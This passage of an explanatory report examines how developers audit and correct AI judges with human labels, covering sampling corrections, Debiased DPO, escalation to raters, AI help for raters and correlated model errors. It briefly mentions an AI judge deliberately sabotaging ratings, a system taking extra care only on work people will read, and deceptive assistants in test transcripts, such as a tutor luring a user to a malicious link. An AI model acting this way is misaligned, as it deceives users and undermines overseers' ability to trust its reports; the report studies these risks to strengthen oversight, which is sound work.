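The same experiments show why the developer can't skip the audit. Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of MMLU questions, but when its answers were used as the answer key, the ranking of the ten best models was badly out of order. A better model is right on some questions that the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks those answers as errors. If each model is right whenever the judge is, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong, then on questions with two options the judge ranks the models in reverse order. Because the bias depends on the model being evaluated, a correction measured for last year's model may be wrong for this year's.

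The limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than doing. A model that couldn't write a correct program may still read a test report accurately. A specialised judge trained on plenty of human labels can also be more accurate than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half the error rate could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Audits therefore save the most human labels on tasks where developers can break the judgment into simple checks, and the fewest on open-ended expert work at the edge of what models can do.

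### Auditing doubtful items more often

A uniform audit spends many human labels on items the judge almost never gets wrong. Developers can audit doubtful items more often and still get an unbiased estimate, provided they know each item's chance of selection and keep it above zero. If an item has a probability π of being audited, its entry in the average is

AI label + (human label − AI label)/π if it is audited, and just the AI label if it isn't

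A gap between the human and AI labels on an item with a 4% chance of selection counts 25 times, because that item stands for about 25 similar items, most of which nobody checked.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the best probability of auditing an item is proportional to the square root of the AI judge's expected squared error on it, except that people should label every item above a certain level of doubt. Suppose the judge is wrong on 2% of easy items, which make up 90% of the total, and on 32% of hard ones. The error rate is 16 times as high on hard items, so people should audit them four times as often. If people audit 5% of all items, they would then check about 4% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. This reduces the variance of the correction by about a third compared with auditing every item with the same 5% probability.

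Random audits give even the AI judge's confident verdicts some chance of human review, which escalation and uncertainty sampling don't guarantee. If the judge is confidently wrong about some type of item, people still review about 4% of those items, and the estimate stays right on average. The estimate does get noisier, because each of the few errors they catch has a large weight.

In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. Selective auditing reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed to label everything with the expensive judge. The "expensive" labels were majority votes over ten runs of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, not human judgments, and the cheap judge was a small model trained to predict them. In another test, people labelled whether answers were correct and supported by a cited document. Mixing cheap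 and expensive labels helped there too, but selective auditing did little better than auditing at a uniform rate, because the judge's stated uncertainty varied too little from item to item and was a poor guide to the actual errors.

A developer can set one audit rate for each type of item instead of rating each item's difficulty. In an example of Kim's, ρ² is 0.8 for 500 items of one type and 0.3 for 500 of another. Matching the precision of 200 human labels then takes 33 human labels on the first type and 61 on the second, or 94 in all, compared with about 101 if both types share a single rate. Kim found a larger saving, up to 12.9%, when the types differed more (ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1).

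Developers usually have to discover which types are difficult as they go. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied a survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, in which an AI model predicted each respondent's answers. The variance in human answers that the AI predictions couldn't explain was ten times as large for the hardest question as for the easiest. If the questions matter equally and labels cost the same, the number of human labels should again be proportional to the square root of this variance, so the hardest question needs about three times as many as the easiest.

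The algorithm starts without knowing the variances. It repeatedly buys a label for the question where another label might help most per dollar, favoring questions with few labels so far. Each label improves the estimate for its question and helps show how difficult that question is. On the real survey, the algorithm matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 4.5% fewer human labels, and on synthetic data with up to 22.7% fewer. The gains were larger in invented cases where the questions also differed in importance and price.

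These savings are mostly modest compared with the gain from having a good judge and auditing it at all. Angelopoulos and colleagues likewise found that auditing at the best uniform rate improved substantially on using expensive labels alone in all their experiments, even where targeting added little.

### Several judges and several kinds of human label

A developer with a choice of AI judges at different prices can chain the corrections. The cheapest judge labels every item, a better judge labels a random sample to correct the cheapest, and people label a smaller sample to correct the better judge. The costlier judge's labels are used to adjust the average, whereas in an escalation cascade they replace the verdicts on particular items.

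*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for dividing a budget among any combination of judges. The method uses a small set of fully labelled items, 250 in the main experiments, to estimate how the judges' scores vary with the reference labels and with each other. It then calculates how many labels to buy from each judge, or from several judges on the same item, to minimize variance.

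Cowen-Breen and colleagues first tested their method on Chatbot Arena win rates, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Pro's labels were no more correlated with human choices than Flash's, so Pro was never the best choice on its own. The method relied on Flash at small budgets and used both judges at large ones. In a second experiment, one model checked mathematical solutions for errors after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made its verdicts more accurate but didn't generally reduce their bias, while the correction removed it. In all three experiments, the method had a lower error than any fixed choice of judges at every budget, though in the third, on factual errors in biographies, another Gemini model supplied the reference labels.

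Human judgments can also be cheap or expensive. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) considered a case where two AI models each guess a quantity, such as how polite a message is. A person can quickly say which guess is closer to the truth, or take longer and supply the true value. Their method, preference-calibrated active learning, sets each item's probabilities of getting a comparison, a true value or neither to minimise the variance within the budget.

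Dong and colleagues proved that a developer can't rely on comparisons alone. If two guesses are 7 and 8 and the true score is 4, a person will say that 7 is closer, but the comparison doesn't show that both guesses are far too high. As the share of true scores goes to zero, the estimate no longer converges on the right answer, however many comparisons there are. Comparisons are worth adding only if they give enough information for their price. On a collection of online requests with human politeness scores, a mix of true scores and comparisons estimated the link between hedging words and politeness much more precisely than simpler strategies did. But the researchers generated the comparisons from those scores, so the test left out the mistakes people would make when choosing between two close guesses.

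### Why the audits have to continue

A developer whose AI judge keeps passing its audits may want to phase out the audits. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proved a limit on doing so for rankings such as Chatbot Arena's, where a website shows users two models' answers and records which they prefer. The website chooses which models to compare and may show some pairs less and less often, for example because one of the models is expensive to run.

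In ordinary sampling, the typical error halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples. Suppose people don't all pick the same winner for a particular pair, and the chance of showing that pair to a person falls towards zero as comparisons accumulate. The theorem states that no well-behaved method can then keep reducing the error in the pair's estimated win rate at the ordinary rate, even with help from a fixed AI judge. The judge can predict the average human choice very well, but only human votes would reveal a slight difference between its prediction and human opinion, and votes on that pair arrive ever more slowly.

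The theorem doesn't rule out an estimate that converges more slowly, and the sampling rate can be small as long as it doesn't tend to zero. A better judge also lowers the rate needed for a given precision. Sargent and colleagues turned this into a procedure that learns how far a website can reduce its random comparisons. In synthetic tests, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. Only a judge that reproduced every individual human choice would make human sampling unnecessary.

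Human votes are scarce even on a popular site. Sargent and colleagues cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the votes were consistent with the top model ranking anywhere from 1st to 29th.

### Correcting AI labels during training

The audit described so far corrects only an average, which doesn't help train a policy. Training depends on the differences between scores, and subtracting 5 points from every score leaves those unchanged. If the judge favours long answers, the correction has to apply to the pairs where length caused a wrong judgment.

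Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the correction to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. They start from DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable the policy has made it compared with the starting policy. For responses A and B, A's lead is

m = β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

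where π is the policy's probability for a response, π₀ is the starting policy's, and β is a constant that controls how readily the policy moves. The loss on a pair is ln(1 + exp(−m)) if the label prefers A and ln(1 + exp(m)) if it prefers B. With m = 2, those losses are about 0.13 and 2.13, so a label for B penalises the policy heavily for favouring A.

In Debiased DPO, the AI judge labels N pairs and also labels the n pairs that have human labels. The corrected loss is

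average loss with AI labels on the N pairs − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on the n pairs

This has the same form as the corrected average. When the person and the judge agree, the two losses in the brackets cancel. If the judge chose A and the person chose B, the difference is −m, so subtracting it adds w × m to the sum, and training reduces A's lead. With enough such pairs, the policy can learn which features misled the judge and discount them on pairs that no person has seen.

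The weight w matters when the human-labelled pairs come from a different source than the AI-labelled ones, such as an old public dataset. It is the probability of a pair of responses under the source of the AI-labelled pairs, divided by its probability under the source of the human-labelled pairs. If both sets come from the same source, w is 1. Otherwise the developer has to estimate it, as Xia and colleagues did with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart.

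The analysis bounds how far the trained policy's reward can fall short of the ideal. The part of the bound that depends on human labels shrinks with ν/n, where ν is the rate at which people and the AI judge disagree and n is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate about halves the number of human labels needed for the same bound. The result assumes, among other things, that rewards are bounded. This matters because the added term m has no lower limit, so a policy that memorised the human-labelled pairs could keep reducing the loss without learning anything general.

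The experiments used AI judges deliberately biased towards the first response listed, longer summaries, or text to which the judge itself assigned high probability. The judges agreed with the reference labels on only 63 to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training pairs had reference labels. Ordinary DPO used the same mixture of labels without correction.

| Win rate of the trained policy | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Debiased DPO | Reference labels on every pair |
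|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 55% of the gap to full reference labelling on film reviews, 29% on summaries and 35% on dialogue. The dialogue figures have margins of error of nearly 2 points, so the gain there could be noise. The margins also don't include variation between training runs.

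The results on summaries suggest how many human labels the correction can replace. Debiased DPO won 73.4% of comparisons with reference labels on 10% of the pairs, while the uncorrected mixture won 72.5% with reference labels on 30%. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training, judged the summaries instead, the two were about equal, with Debiased DPO at 72.5% and the mixture at 72.9%. Mixing labels without correction also achieved little in the RLTHF experiments. Unlike the remedy used there, Debiased DPO doesn't require the developer to guess which AI labels are doubtful.

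However, none of the reference labels came directly from people. A sentiment model supplied them for film reviews, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue and also decided the win rates in the table for those two tasks. The experiments therefore show that the method can remove an artificial bias relative to a consistent reference. Human labellers would be less consistent, and the correction may not hold once the policy's responses have moved away from the audited pairs.

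### Auditing research that people may not understand

All these corrections assume that a person can supply the right label given enough time. That is doubtful when the items are whole research projects done by AI. People could grade a random sample of projects like those in Alexander's experiment and use their grades to correct the AI grades in the usual way. But someone who can't follow an analysis may pass it because the report is well written, and the correction would then carry that mistake into the estimate.

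A comprehension audit would first measure whether people understand the work. An auditor would have a fixed amount of time to explain why a randomly chosen project's conclusion follows and to predict what would happen if one step changed. If the auditor couldn't do this, the project would fail even if its conclusion was correct, because nobody would have been able to notice an error.

The arithmetic is the same as for a cascade's threshold. If 59 randomly chosen projects all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that auditors would fail fewer than 5% of all the projects. If each audit takes three hours (an invented figure), auditing the sample takes 177 hours, whether the AI system produced 1,000 projects or 100,000. The developer should draw the sample only after the projects are finished, so that the system can't take more care over the ones that people will read.

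## The case for giving human judges AI help

An audit moves AI labels towards the auditors' verdicts, and escalation replaces an AI verdict with a person's, so both methods pass on human mistakes. Some researchers would spend money on making each human judgment more accurate, by giving the person an AI assistant that finds sources, points out flaws or does part of the checking. Greater accuracy raises q, the chance that the person is right, in the escalation rule (q − p)L > h.

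In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to write criticisms of code produced by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors working with such critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone, with fewer false reports.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a more detailed test from Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for complementarity, where people and AI judges together are more accurate than either alone. They expect people to remain useful even as AI judges improve, because a policy that learns to exploit one kind of judge may not fool the other, and a sufficiently capable AI judge might deliberately sabotage the ratings.

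Rishub Jain left DeepMind in May 2026 and started a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with Joshua Jacob, who had also worked at Google. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) reports that they had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. They plan to build a judge that combines people and AI, and a leaderboard that compares it with human reviewers and AI-only judges to find out where human input helps most. They accept that AI may be the best judge of AI. According to Bloomberg, some of Jain's DeepMind colleagues had been discouraged because the work there showed only a modest gain over AI-only judging.

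### Escalating 280 sentences out of 1,918

The DeepMind raters judged whether individual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. In an example the researchers invented, an answer about why some lakes are green states that certain nutrients act as fertilizers for algae. Three specially trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference label.

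The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into its separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. They took the majority verdict as the final one and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the confidence. If 30 of 33 verdicts were "accurate", the confidence was 91%.

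It was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Single raters, recruited through Prolific and free to search the web, were right on 75.1%. Majority votes of several raters were right on 80.6%, or 84.7% by the figure in the paper's appendix, which is still below the AI judge. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or less. The gain from sending them those sentences can be worked out as follows:

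1. The AI judge was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, or about 1,682.
2. On the 280 it was least sure about, it was right on 60.5%, or about 169. It was therefore right on about 1,513 of the other 1,638, which is 92.4%.
3. The raters' majority votes were right on 71.3% of the 280, or about 200.
4. Together that makes 1,713 correct verdicts out of 1,918, or 89.3%.

Escalation thus corrected a net 31 sentences and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. This gain is slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 study of several kinds of task, found a gain of only 0.4 points.

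The raters still got about 80 of the 280 sentences wrong. Perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to 93.5%, so better human judgment could add at most 4.2 points. The other 125 errors were on sentences the AI judge was confident about, which no person saw.

### What the raters should see

Jain and colleagues tried to raise the raters' accuracy by showing them parts of the AI judge's output. It wasn't obvious that this would help, since the AI judge did worse than people on these sentences. The researchers divided raters from the same pool into ten groups averaging 72 people, with participants from the first experiment spread evenly across them. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI judge's output.

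Only the selection with search results and quoted evidence but no conclusions clearly helped. It raised the accuracy of single raters on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. To see why the fuller displays did less well, we have to separate the sentences the AI judge got right from those it got wrong. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers explains that an assistant can raise average accuracy while making people worse than they would be alone whenever it is mistaken, which is called over-reliance. Under-reliance is when people reject or ignore correct help.

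| What single raters saw | Right when the AI verdict was right | Right when the AI verdict was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with explanations and labels | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The AI judge was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and 0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × 45% is about 69.8%. Raters who saw the AI judge's explanations and labels followed it more often when it was right, but also when it was wrong. Neither a warning that the output could be misleading nor a display of the judge's confidence prevented this.

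The table also suggests when each display would be best. Suppose the AI judge is right on a share p of some group of sentences, and raters respond to right and wrong verdicts at the rates in the table. Their accuracy is then

The weighted average is 79.3% × p + 64.0% × (1 − p) with evidence alone and 86% × p + 45% × (1 − p) with everything shown.

Showing raters the evidence alone is better until p reaches about 74%. Above about 76%, the AI judge's own verdict is more accurate than a rater with either display, so there is no reason to ask a person. Showing the labels and explanations is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between those two values. The rates would change somewhat on easier sentences, but the calculation shows why a display that looks helpful across a whole dataset may be the wrong one for the cases that reach a person.

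The researchers also tried a form of debate that showed raters two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unassisted raters, though the difference could be noise. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI judge, but they didn't benefit from it when it was right either. This was a weak test of debate, because the display had twice as much text as the next longest one and the model had not been trained to argue both sides. Showing raters search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference.

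Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Their overall accuracy barely changed, and those who saw the explanations and labels still over-relied on them.

The 6-point gain from evidence is less certain than it looks from its p-value of 0.023, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 19% (1 − 0.977⁹), assuming the comparisons are independent.

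### How the benefit changed with practice

Each sentence in the ten-group experiment had too few ratings for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues tested the evidence display again with more ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences. Combining these votes with the AI judge's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted people judged the hard sentences.

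But anyone from the earlier experiments could take part in this one, so some of the two-point gain may have come from practice. A later round of experiments suggests that much of it did. In that round, single raters without help were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3% and slightly better than less practised raters had done with evidence. Escalating to these unassisted raters gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, negligibly different from the 90.5% with evidence.

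The full display made the practised raters less accurate. Those who saw the AI judge's explanations, labels and confidence were right on 70.0% of the hard sentences, 4 percentage points below those with no help. Escalating to the raters with the full display gave 88.9% accuracy overall, lower than escalating to unassisted novices in the first round.

The ten-group experiment gives a cleaner estimate of how much the evidence itself helped, because nobody took part in more than one group. The gain of 6 points applied to 14.6% of the sentences, so it came to about 0.9 points over the whole dataset. A developer who keeps the same raters for months can't assume that even this gain will last, and would have to retest the assistant as the raters improve.

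### When people and AI together beat both

The raters in this experiment were better than the AI judge on the sentences they received, which is the favourable case for giving people AI help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size.

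People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In a typical experiment, an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to use the stronger one alone.

The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. Where people alone outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI system was stronger, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an AI system of the same accuracy on different tasks:

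| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI system is wrong, so they take its correct advice and reject the rest. People who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI system and are often wrong when they do.

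This explains how escalation can make assistance work. The AI judge did better than the raters across all 1,918 sentences, as with the hotel reviews, but the raters did better on the 280 where its confidence was lowest, as with the birds. Assistance can therefore fail on a whole dataset but work on a well-chosen part of it, even with the same AI and the same people.

Even an AI assistant that is more accurate than the person is of little help if it knows only what the person would have found anyway. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the benefit of help as the value of the information it adds to the person's own, minus the loss when the person misuses it. The pair, the AI system alone or the person alone may perform best, depending on the AI system's skill and how much its information overlaps with the person's. On this account, quotations from pages a rater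 hadn't found add information, while a label alone mainly creates an opportunity for misuse.

Nearly all of the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate the spread of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. From 420 papers, they estimated that people with AI help did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second estimate rests on the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage, but the pattern matches that of the 2024 analysis, which drew on almost entirely different studies.

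In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI did separate parts of the task had better results. This fits the DeepMind finding that the most useful assistant did the searching and left the verdict to the rater. The 2026 result is only a correlation, however, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind that average included conditions in which people found out whether their answers were right. When people saw AI explanations without such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback,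 they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty around the second figure includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. A developer could provide feedback by mixing in items that already have reference labels, but such items are hardest to get for work that nobody can yet check reliably.

### What assistance adds to escalation

If a developer already sends only uncertain cases to people, giving those people AI help may not add much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with another fact-checking experiment, using statements from a public database and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They first measured V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI system's estimate, x, of the probability that it is true. If x is accurate, the AI system's answer is correct with probability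 x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The developer should therefore let the AI system decide when that probability exceeds V(x), and ask a person otherwise.

Suppose the AI system gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and people who see that figure classify such statements correctly 88% of the time. The AI system should decide, because people would overrule it too often and lower accuracy by 7 points. If it gives a statement a 55% chance and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide. These figures are invented, but the researchers found that people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information.

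This is the opposite of the over-reliance in the DeepMind study, but the two findings are compatible. The DeepMind raters saw written arguments about cases on which the AI judge was unsure, and a person can be too easily persuaded by a weak argument yet too slow to accept a number that expresses high confidence.

In a second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested five policies. Showing people the AI prediction improved accuracy significantly when they had to decide every case. It added almost nothing when the AI system could decide the cases with confident predictions and people saw its predictions only on the rest. An uncertain prediction is close to 50%, so it is of little use to a person. The experiment didn't test an assistant that supplies new evidence, which might still have helped.

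In an August 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. They kept the measured V(x) but used the new model's predictions, many more of which were confident. The best policy sent far fewer cases to people than before, though still a substantial share, and was only negligibly more accurate than the AI system alone. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given prediction from the new model as they did to the same prediction from the old one. It also applies to people without special training judging statements with known answers.

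### Comparing help with more raters

Every form of help in the DeepMind experiment made raters slower, although an assistant that finds the sources could save a rater time. In the first round, unassisted raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour on the whole dataset, or one every 2.4 minutes. Raters with evidence completed 14.8 an hour on the harder sentences, or one every 4.1 minutes. Hard sentences probably take longer anyway, so evidence may add less than the 1.7-minute difference.

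A developer could instead spend the same time on more raters. In the first round, majority votes used an average of 5.5 unassisted ratings per sentence, which took about 13 minutes at 2.4 minutes each, and were right on 71.3% of the hard sentences. A single rater with evidence took about 4 minutes and, in the ten-group experiment, was right on 73.3%. The figures come from different rounds, but they suggest that evidence was a much better use of less practised raters' time than more votes, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the same sentences and voting doesn't remove them.

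Practised raters, by contrast, got no detectable benefit from evidence, but combining three or four of their ratings did improve accuracy. The overall accuracy of 90.3% implies that their majority votes were right on about 78% of the hard sentences, compared with 74.1% for single ratings. A developer with experienced raters would therefore do better to pay for second and third ratings than to provide evidence.

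The gain in accuracy also has to justify the extra time. If evidence adds 1.7 minutes to each rating and corrects 6 verdicts in 100, each corrected verdict takes about 28 extra minutes of work. At the £9 an hour that Hakimi and colleagues paid their crowd workers, that is a little over £4. Leaving aside the cost of running the assistant, the help would be worthwhile if a wrong verdict costs more than that. For experts paid a hundred times as much, the same gain would cost over £400 per corrected verdict, unless the assistant saved them time.

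### Why auditors shouldn't see the AI label

The cheapest form of assistance is to show people the AI label and ask them to correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective labelling tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. Someone who has approved a long run of correct suggestions may read the next one even less carefully.

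This matters most when human labels are used to measure the AI judge. The researchers found that the same language models scored much higher against the assisted labels than against labels from people working alone, because the assisted people had moved towards the models' answers. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

A random audit would go wrong in the same way if the auditors saw the AI verdicts. In the earlier example, an audit found an AI judge 5 points too lenient and lowered the estimated pass rate from 74% to 69%. Suppose the auditors had seen the judge's verdicts and accepted half of the passes and half of the fails they would otherwise have overturned. The measured error would have been 2.5 points and the corrected rate 71.5%. More audits wouldn't remove the difference, because the auditors would share part of the judge's bias.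 A developer can give auditors search results and quotations selected by the AI judge, as long as the selection isn't slanted, but should hide the judge's verdict until the auditors have recorded their own.

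## Whether a pipeline can tell which AI judgments are wrong

Even good reviewers can only correct the items that reach them. Escalation and active learning both need a cheap signal to identify doubtful items, usually the AI judge's confidence or its disagreement with another model. If the signal is poor, a developer gains little over choosing items for review at random.

### A gain of four items in 952

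*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested confidence as a signal of which AI judgments are wrong. It used 1,886 items from nine datasets, including graduate-level science questions, questions about long stories, factual questions that need a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. The AI judge was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which on most items answered a question rather than assessing another model's answer. It answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer, averaged the confidence it stated when giving that answer, and adjusted these averages to fit the accuracy observed on a calibration set. About 420 crowd workers answered the same items, and their majority answer counted as the human verdict.

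The researchers dropped one dataset on which the AI judge was right 98.3% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining items to choose thresholds and tested the routing on the other 952. The AI judge alone was right on 68.9% of these (656 items), people on 49.9%, and the best routing rule on 69.3% (660 items). Three of the four extra items were factual search questions and one was a science question. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the gain may be noise.

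On 8.9% of items, or about 85, people were right and the AI judge was wrong, so perfect routing would have reached 77.8%. Actual routing gained only 0.4 of those 8.9 points.

The paper's explanation is that the AI judge's confidence was distributed similarly over right and wrong verdicts. According to its appendix, this is true of deception but not of the tasks in general. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict from the 306 deception transcripts, the right one has the higher confidence only about half the time, as it would by chance. The researchers tried 39 ways of calculating confidence, and none did noticeably better. Recalibration can't fix this, because it changes the confidence scores without ranking the verdicts better. On a sample of 191 items from all eight datasets, however, the best method gave the right verdict in such a pair the higher confidence 81% of the time.

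Yet even there, the questions with low confidence were mostly hard for both people and the AI judge. The 191 items were those with the lowest confidence in each dataset, and 122 of them were in the test set. On these 122, the AI judge was right 37.7% of the time and the majority of people 35.2%. The left side of the escalation rule (q − p)L > h was therefore negative on average, so sending all of these items to people would have lowered accuracy even if their time were free. Perfect routing within this group would have raised accuracy to 53.3%, with people correcting 19 of the AI judge's errors. The other 66 or so correctable errors were among items on which the AI judge was more confident.

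### Help with the least confident items

The researchers also gave people two kinds of AI help on the low-confidence items. In one, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised the accuracy of single raters from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI judge's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on items the AI judge had got right but only 5.3 points on items it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be noise. When the AI judge was wrong, participants adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

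In the other, the model split each item into about nine subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about, left the rest to a person, and combined the answers. This suited questions that require a chain of look-ups. On 20 factual search questions, majority accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On 12 science questions it fell from 50% to 8%, and on the 17 deception transcripts every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the case into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person who sees only the parts an AI judge is unsure about may never learn that it has misunderstood the task.

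Neither kind of help raised the accuracy of routing on the full test set above 69.3%.

### Why fact-checking went better

Jain and colleagues gained 1.6 points by escalating uncertain sentences to people, four times the gain in the multi-domain study, possibly because their confidence signal was better. Verdicts were wrong about three times as often on their low-confidence sentences as in the whole dataset (39.5% against 12.3%). In the multi-domain study, the ratio was only two (62.3% against 31.1%), although choosing the least confident items within each dataset may have lowered it.

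Their signal was the share of repeated runs that gave the same verdict, which works better in some settings than in others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined the same kind of signal with 50 runs per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 36%. The two models were about equally accurate overall, but GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered its figure from 39% to 28%. These are 2025 models, so the percentages are out of date, but a developer can't assume that a stronger model's agreement with itself is a more reliable sign that its answer is right.

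The type of task probably contributed too. A careful person with a search engine can check a factual sentence without specialist knowledge, which isn't true of a problem in organic chemistry. On the factual search questions in the multi-domain study, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, a difference of only three items. Jain and colleagues found almost exactly the same gain.

People's errors also have to be independent enough of the AI judge's. In the fact-checking study, human majorities were 9 points less accurate on the low-confidence sentences than overall, while the AI judge was 27 points less accurate. In the multi-domain study, the drops were 15 and 31 points. But the AI judge's overall lead over people may matter more than either drop. It was 7 points in the fact-checking study and 19 points in the multi-domain study. If people's accuracy on the multi-domain items had fallen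 by only 9 points, they would have been right on about 41% of the low-confidence ones, only 3 points ahead of the AI judge. The two studies used different models, raters and tasks, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the overall lead from that of the drops.

Routing cases to people by the kind of threat may also work better than routing them by confidence, because it might catch errors that confidence can't find. In one of the deception datasets, people caught manipulation that the AI judge missed, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address. The AI judge caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. The researchers noticed this pattern only after reading the disagreements, and they haven't yet tested a router based on it.

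### Whether a second AI judge would notice

A developer can instead run two AI judges and send people the items they disagree on. This finds an error only if the second judge doesn't make the same one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would have agreed 33% of the time. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Even unrelated models would agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the rate was higher for more accurate models, including pairs from different companies.

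Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that uses the probability a model gives to every option. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that two models give to the right answer, and k the number of options. Then

observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

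chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

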